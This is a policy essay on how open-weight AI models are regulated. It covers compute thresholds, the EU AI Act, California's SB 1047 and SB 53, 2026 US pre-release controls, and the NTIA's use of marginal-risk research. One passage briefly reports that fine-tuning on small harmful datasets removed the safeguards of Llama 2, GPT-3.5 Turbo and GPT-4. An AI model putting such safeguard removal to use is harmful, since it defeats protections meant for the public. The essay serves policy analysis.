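The usual way to decide which models to regulate is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to give the government the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not prohibit publishing model weights. President Trump revoked it when he took office in 2025.

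The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that any model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counted eight models above this threshold on the day the Act came into force, including two with open weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

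The Act exempts open models from many of its ordinary duties, unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a model must also have a free and open-source licence, and many open-weight models come with restrictions that such a licence does not allow. A model can therefore be open by CRFM's definition and still not qualify for the exemption.

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

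training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the same as weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The table shows the formula's results for three of Meta's models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU line |
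|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the US government's 2024 report on open-weight models, used Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B to show that numerical limits go out of date. Llama 3 8B is about a ninth the size of Llama 2 70B, yet it performed about as well less than a year later. A limit of 50 billion parameters would have covered only the older model.

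The same pair of models is weak evidence against a compute threshold. Meta trained the small model on far more text, so it used only 14% less computation than the large one, and both would have fallen on the same side of almost any compute threshold. Both were also far below the thresholds that governments chose.

There are better reasons to doubt compute thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation. They increasingly let models use more computation when answering a question, which isn't included in a limit on training compute. They also train models on the output of larger models, and it is unclear which model's computation should count. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that an AI system's abilities also depend increasingly on the software around the model.

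### Impact or compute?

Bommasani set out an alternative in *Drawing Lines: Tiers for Foundation Models* in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. He argued that regulators should give the most scrutiny to models with the most demonstrated impact on society. Two weeks later Stanford CRFM (2023) published a detailed proposal by Bommasani, Liang and three colleagues, who described it as a compromise for the negotiators and not as their ideal law. Under the proposal, all commercial or well-resourced developers would disclose basic facts, such as data sources, computing power, known risks and test results. Developers of "high-impact" models would also have to test for risks, give approved outside auditors access, secure their weights and report harms.

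They suggested measuring impact by, for example, the number of paying customers, of applications built on the model, or of people using those applications. They acknowledged that this is harder for open models, whose developers may not know who uses them, and proposed requiring companies to declare which models their products depend on. They compared these declarations to citations, which researchers can count even though they cannot see who reads their papers.

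The analogy works for businesses, but fraudsters and terrorists would not report their use of a model through citations. The number of users is also a poor measure of the gravest dangers, since one user may be enough to start an epidemic. Moreover, impact can be measured only after release. This delay is tolerable for a closed model because the developer can add safeguards when it becomes popular, but a duty to test an open model for dangerous abilities would take effect after the weights had spread. An impact threshold is well suited to harms that grow with use, such as biased hiring software or the failure of a model that thousands of companies depend on.

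Compute thresholds have their greatest advantage in timing, since they can be applied before a model exists. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them on the grounds that training compute correlates with a model's abilities, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which developers to look at, and to use tests of the model to decide what those developers must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, takes the same position and calls a model's abilities a better proxy for risk than its training compute.

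The two sides disagree less than their public positions suggest. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, lists three camps: researchers who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. He puts *Drawing Lines* in the third camp. In practice, the remaining disagreement is about what should happen to a model that exceeds the compute threshold before anyone has used it. Heim and Koessler would have it tested, while a rule based only on impact would require nothing at that stage.

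The EU took something from each side. It adopted two tiers, as CRFM had proposed, but made compute the default test. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as evaluation results or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. In their 2024 analysis, Bommasani and colleagues were more critical of what the Act left out. It did not guarantee outside researchers access to models or let users report harms, and the only information it required developers of these models to disclose publicly was a summary of the training data.

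### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

The sharpest fight over open weights concerned SB 1047, a safety bill that California state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold, and it required developers to be able to shut them down completely. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts, Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, objected that the bill would "shackle open-source development" because nobody would build on a model that might stop working. Wiener pointed to amendments that limited key duties to models the developer still controlled, and to a $10 million threshold below which people who fine-tuned a model took on no duties of their own.

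That amendment relieved open developers of a shutdown duty they could not meet, but it also meant the duty no longer covered the copies that nobody could shut down. I doubt any drafting could keep the duty in force after the weights are published without discouraging developers from publishing them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked Li and two other academics for advice. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and Liang was a senior adviser. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that policymakers focus on the marginal risk of foundation models in general, not only open ones.

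Bommasani and colleagues advised against basing thresholds on training compute alone. They thought compute might work best as an easily applied initial filter, which is essentially Heim and Koessler's position. They wanted the measure to fit the purpose of the rule, so the threshold might be based on tests of dangerous abilities in a law against misuse, or on the number of users in a law about widespread disruption. They acknowledged that open developers may not know their models' downstream impact, and that some duties are impractical if a developer learns only after deployment that they apply. They also cautioned against generic measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build very influential models.

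LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on the draft, accepted that a law needs some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete. The final report likewise recommended a way to change what the thresholds measure as well as their values.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the California Senate press release, it turns companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

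SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but an open developer can comply with it because most of the duties concern what the company itself knows and does. The law requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, which leaves them free to release the weights later. This is close to what CRFM researchers had long recommended. The revenue test fits less well with the California report's warning about company size, since a small firm could train a very capable model and avoid the heaviest duties. The law does require the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year.

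### Controls before release in 2026

The federal government has since moved towards something like licensing without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

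Anthropic could withdraw its models because it had never published the weights. With an open-weight model, the government would be able to act only during the 30 days before release. The same limit applies in Europe, where in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market.

Three proposals in Congress would put such controls on a legal footing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None is law:

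- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. For open weights, its effect would depend mainly on how early the regulator used the power to block a model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is licensing in the sense that Guha and colleagues criticised, and for an open-weight model the approval would be the regulator's one real chance to prevent its spread.
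- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Evaluators inside a company could examine an open-weight model before its release as easily as a closed one. Assigning liability is harder because someone outside the company may have retrained the model before it caused harm. The California report suggested that lawmakers might give different duties to a model's original developer and to anyone who modifies it. Without such a distinction, a liability law would revive the problem that CRFM described in 2023.

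## How advocates and the NTIA used CRFM's arguments

Two years before these bills, the US government considered whether to restrict open weights. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report to the president on the question. The NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024, the day before Kapoor and colleagues released their main paper on marginal risk, and counted 332 comments. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024.

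### The Stanford response

On 27 March, 21 people sent the NTIA a joint response, which Stanford HAI (2024) published. They signed in a personal capacity, and 16 of them, including Liang, Bommasani, Klyman, Kapoor and Narayanan, were also authors of the paper. They made four main requests:

- The government should put marginal risk first. Agencies should compare open models directly with closed ones and with existing technology, and should use such assessments when they buy AI systems.
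- It should pay for more research into the risks of both open and closed models, and consider making developers disclose more.
- It should look for remedies downstream of the weights, even for abusive imagery, where the signatories thought the added risk was most severe.
- It should avoid putting heavier burdens on open developers than on richer closed ones, for example through liability for what strangers do with a model.

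The signatories summarised the paper's review of seven studies and concluded that the NTIA had too little evidence for a decisive recommendation about the risks. They added that anyone who claims that open models pose unique risks must show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. Except for abusive imagery, they wanted no substantive duties placed on developers until there was substantial evidence.

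This last step goes beyond the paper's findings. A review can show that evidence is missing, but governments also need a rule for what to do until it exists. The Stanford HAI response puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable choice if restrictions have serious downsides and most models are harmless, but the seven studies do not establish whether it is the right one.

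A second comment, sent the same day, starts from the same idea but proposes a different rule. In the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024), 23 people asked for "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to a release's risk, rather than wholesale restrictions. They wanted policy to lean towards openness. They cited Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk, but thought analysts should apply it at every level of access between fully closed and fully open, such as letting outsiders fine-tune a model in a controlled setting without giving them the weights.

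Bommasani, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed both comments. The comments are compatible on most points, but they differ on whether a developer should release a model while the evidence is still missing or wait a little and test it first.

### How advocates used the idea

The NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed with a marginal-risk analysis, and endnote 30 of its report quotes 17 comments in support, including those from Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, the software company Databricks and the US Chamber of Commerce. The idea appeals to supporters of open models because it subjects closed models to the same scrutiny. It also lets supporters ask for evidence without denying that the dangers exist.

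But "there is insufficient evidence of added risk" is a weaker claim than "the added risk is low", because a risk that hasn't been studied enough may still be high. Kapoor and colleagues made the weaker claim about most kinds of misuse. They called the added risk low only for the automated discovery of software flaws, and they called it considerable for intimate imagery.

Some advocates kept to this distinction. In the passage the NTIA quotes, GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, quoted the paper accurately and wrote that nobody had yet adequately made the case for a substantial marginal risk. But CDT applied this claim to "existing or imminent" models, and the paper offered little about models that did not exist yet.

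Databricks went much further, telling the NTIA that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks" and that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". The paper does not support this, because it provides no method for weighing benefits against risks and acknowledges that the economic benefits were largely undocumented.

In its comment, CDT also doubted that removable safeguards are a key difference between open and closed models, because fine-tuning had removed them from both. One team largely removed the safeguards of Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning each on fewer than 100 harmful examples. Another team used 340 examples to undo GPT-4's safeguards, with a 95% success rate.

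This weakens the case for closed release, but a closed developer can still respond to misuse. CDT itself noted that Microsoft changed its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift.

CDT and Mozilla had also drafted a joint letter, which civil society groups and academics sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 25 March. According to CDT, the letter warned that broad regulation based on "speculative risks" could sacrifice substantial benefits and leave critical safety problems unaddressed. The NTIA lists it as another call for marginal-risk assessment. Companies sent similar messages, many of which appear in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The Open Source Initiative campaigns for open source and chose which responses to include, so the page is not a reliable guide to the balance of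 opinion across all the comments.

Biosecurity experts at Johns Hopkins University also cited Kapoor and colleagues and agreed that marginal risk matters. But they asked the government to prepare, though not yet impose, export controls on open models with dangerous biological abilities. One of their examples was Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans, showing that others can put back what a developer leaves out of an open model.

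The Johns Hopkins experts also pointed out that none of the small studies so far had tested models trained specifically on material such as the virology literature. They saw gaps in the evidence about marginal risk as a reason to prepare controls, while Databricks used marginal risk as part of its argument for releasing even the most capable models. The concept itself doesn't favor either position, and the two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about the cases nobody has tested.

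### The authors' affiliations

The paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla AI, CDT and the Open Source Initiative, which develop, host or campaign for open models or open-source software. Liang had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for running and training open models. None of the authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose best models are closed.

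The overlap makes the agreement in endnote 30 less impressive. Five of the comments the endnote quotes came from groups with a direct link to the paper: Stanford's researchers, CDT, Mozilla, Meta and GitHub. It also quotes Microsoft, which owns GitHub. CDT relied on a paper that two of its own staff had helped to write, and a page later quoted a complaint from leaders of the House science committee that research on AI risk is "often self-referential".

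There is a good deal to say in the paper's defence. The authors listed their employers openly, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper after peer review. Its finding on intimate imagery was unwelcome to open developers, and critics can apply the six steps themselves. The authors from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and CDT did not sign the Stanford response, although those from Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative did, as did one of the two from EleutherAI. Closed developers have interests of their own, as the venture capital firm a16z reminded the NTIA when it warned about AI companies that want protection from competition. (The firm had itself invested in Mistral, an open developer.)

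The affiliations therefore justify checking the work but not dismissing it. They matter least for the definition of marginal risk, which people with very different views have adopted. They matter more for judgements that are harder to check, such as which study should represent each kind of misuse and who should bear the burden of proof.

### What the NTIA adopted

The influence of the paper is easy to document. It appears in 15 of the report's 286 endnotes, and the NTIA quotes its definition of marginal risk in the chapter on harms to society. The agency relied on the paper for several specific points:

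- Attackers can already find free tools for detecting software flaws, and may not bother to rebuild their methods around open models.
- Open image models increase the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery beyond both closed models and older technology.
- A larger volume of disinformation may not overwhelm the platforms that distribute it.
- Open developers find it harder than closed ones to learn from how people use their models.

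The agency also wrote that the most effective remedies will often be downstream of the weights, citing an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Its examples include better email filters, content moderation and controls on dangerous materials.

The NTIA's main recommendation was that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The Stanford signatories had written something similar, but that does not prove they caused the NTIA to reach this conclusion. Many other commenters wanted the same result, and the agency relied mainly on RAND's study for biological weapons. The record shows that CRFM's researchers supplied the definition and some of the evidence, but not whether the NTIA would have decided differently without them.

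The NTIA's endnote 30 exaggerates the support for prioritising marginal risk because it cites one document as if it were two. It begins with a long passage on why the government should prioritise marginal risk, which it credits to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group. That passage appears word for word in the Stanford HAI response, but not in the version of the Working Group's comment that the Institute for Advanced Study published. The endnote then quotes another part of the Stanford response under Bommasani's name. The misattribution looks like a clerical slip, since both comments bear the same date and the NTIA quotes the Working Group's comment correctly elsewhere.

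The NTIA made a more serious slip on biological weapons, where the agency itself treated missing evidence as evidence of no risk. It stated without qualification that no current model offered any uplift over information on the internet. A few paragraphs earlier, it had called the comparison with closed models and search engines "unclear", which fits the evidence of the time much better.

Another difficulty was that the order's definitions covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excluded the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 860 million. The NTIA discussed abusive imagery anyway, but this evidence of marginal risk gave little support for restricting the large models it was supposed to consider. Bommasani and colleagues had criticised the same mismatch in licensing proposals.

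### Where the NTIA went further

The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. These two conditions closely follow CRFM's arguments. The risk also had to come from future open models, beyond the risk from those already released. The NTIA included this third condition because restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released.

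The third condition uses the moving baseline, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The NTIA reduced this problem by writing that the condition matters mostly for policies that restrict weights, and that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It did not propose tracking the cumulative increase.

The agency also recommended measuring the lag between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway", and encouraging, or where appropriate requiring, audits of the most capable closed models. The audit results would give policymakers early warning of what open models could soon do.

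In 2024, policymakers seemed to have a fairly long time to act before open-weight models matched closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the lag at about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six to twelve, while Meta thought no general estimate was possible. The more recent average of about four months leaves them much less time. The NTIA's report took nine months from the executive order to publication, and it contained only advice.

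When there is little time to respond, it is important to decide in advance what would justify action. The NTIA wanted officials to choose indicators for each risk, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. The Stanford response had not asked for this. The Working Group had discussed thresholds in detail, separating what a threshold measures from the action it triggers, but nothing shows that the NTIA took the idea from the group.

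An appendix illustrates the method with weapons. Officials first estimate how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, then how easily that person could get the materials. The grid below lists the responses they might consider. "Models" means restricting certain classes of models, including both the release of open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting physical supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models.

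| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | any of the three | any of the three | any of the three | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | any of the three | any of the three | models or materials | materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | any of the three | any of the three | models or materials | nothing |
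| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | nothing | nothing |

If a model would let someone with a relevant master's degree make a weapon from lightly regulated supplies, officials could restrict such models or tighten the rules on the supplies. If making the weapon with the model required a doctorate, they could take no action. The NTIA stressed that the grid shows a way of making decisions and does not recommend particular thresholds.

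The grid partly addresses the criticism that CRFM's approach requires waiting for harm, because experts can fill it in by testing models before anyone has attempted an attack. But the grid does not include a comparison with what the same person could do using a textbook and a search engine, so the experts would have to make that comparison when they estimate how much the model helps.

The NTIA also left open the option of stronger measures. If the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could require licences before release, allow only hosted access to a model, or prohibit its distribution. The agency thought these measures would heavily burden open developers and should require significant evidence.

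It then identified the plan's main weakness, which is that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after" developers have released the models. It proposed better monitoring but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The NTIA's report was not binding, so there was no rule on open weights to repeal, but the monitoring plan lost much of its support. The revocation also ended the order's requirement to report red-teaming results, which the NTIA had described as a significant step towards better evidence.

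The advice against restrictions lasted longer. In its final days, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it went beyond tolerating open models and encouraged them. It left the decision to release weights to developers, promised to improve access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and asked the NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models.

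Several of the plan's reasons resemble CRFM's list of benefits: start-ups can adapt open models, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need weights for research. The plan added a geopolitical argument that American open models could become the standard in much of the world. The NTIA had made a similar point in 2024, but CRFM's paper did not rely on it. A government that wants its country's models to spread has a reason to support them regardless of the results of a marginal-risk assessment.

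Some of the monitoring continued in another form. The US AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That autumn it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which found that they performed worse than American models and that their refusals were much easier to get around. The NTIA had asked for this kind of comparison, although this one was partly meant to assess a foreign competitor.

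Federal policy became more cautious about the most capable models in 2026, but the government's interventions that June concerned closed models. When Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others warned against premature restrictions on open weights that summer, they were defending the position the NTIA had taken two years earlier. The voluntary framework announced in June could also provide part of what the NTIA wanted, since it can give officials an early look at closed models. This would help most with open weights if officials had already decided which findings should lead them to act.
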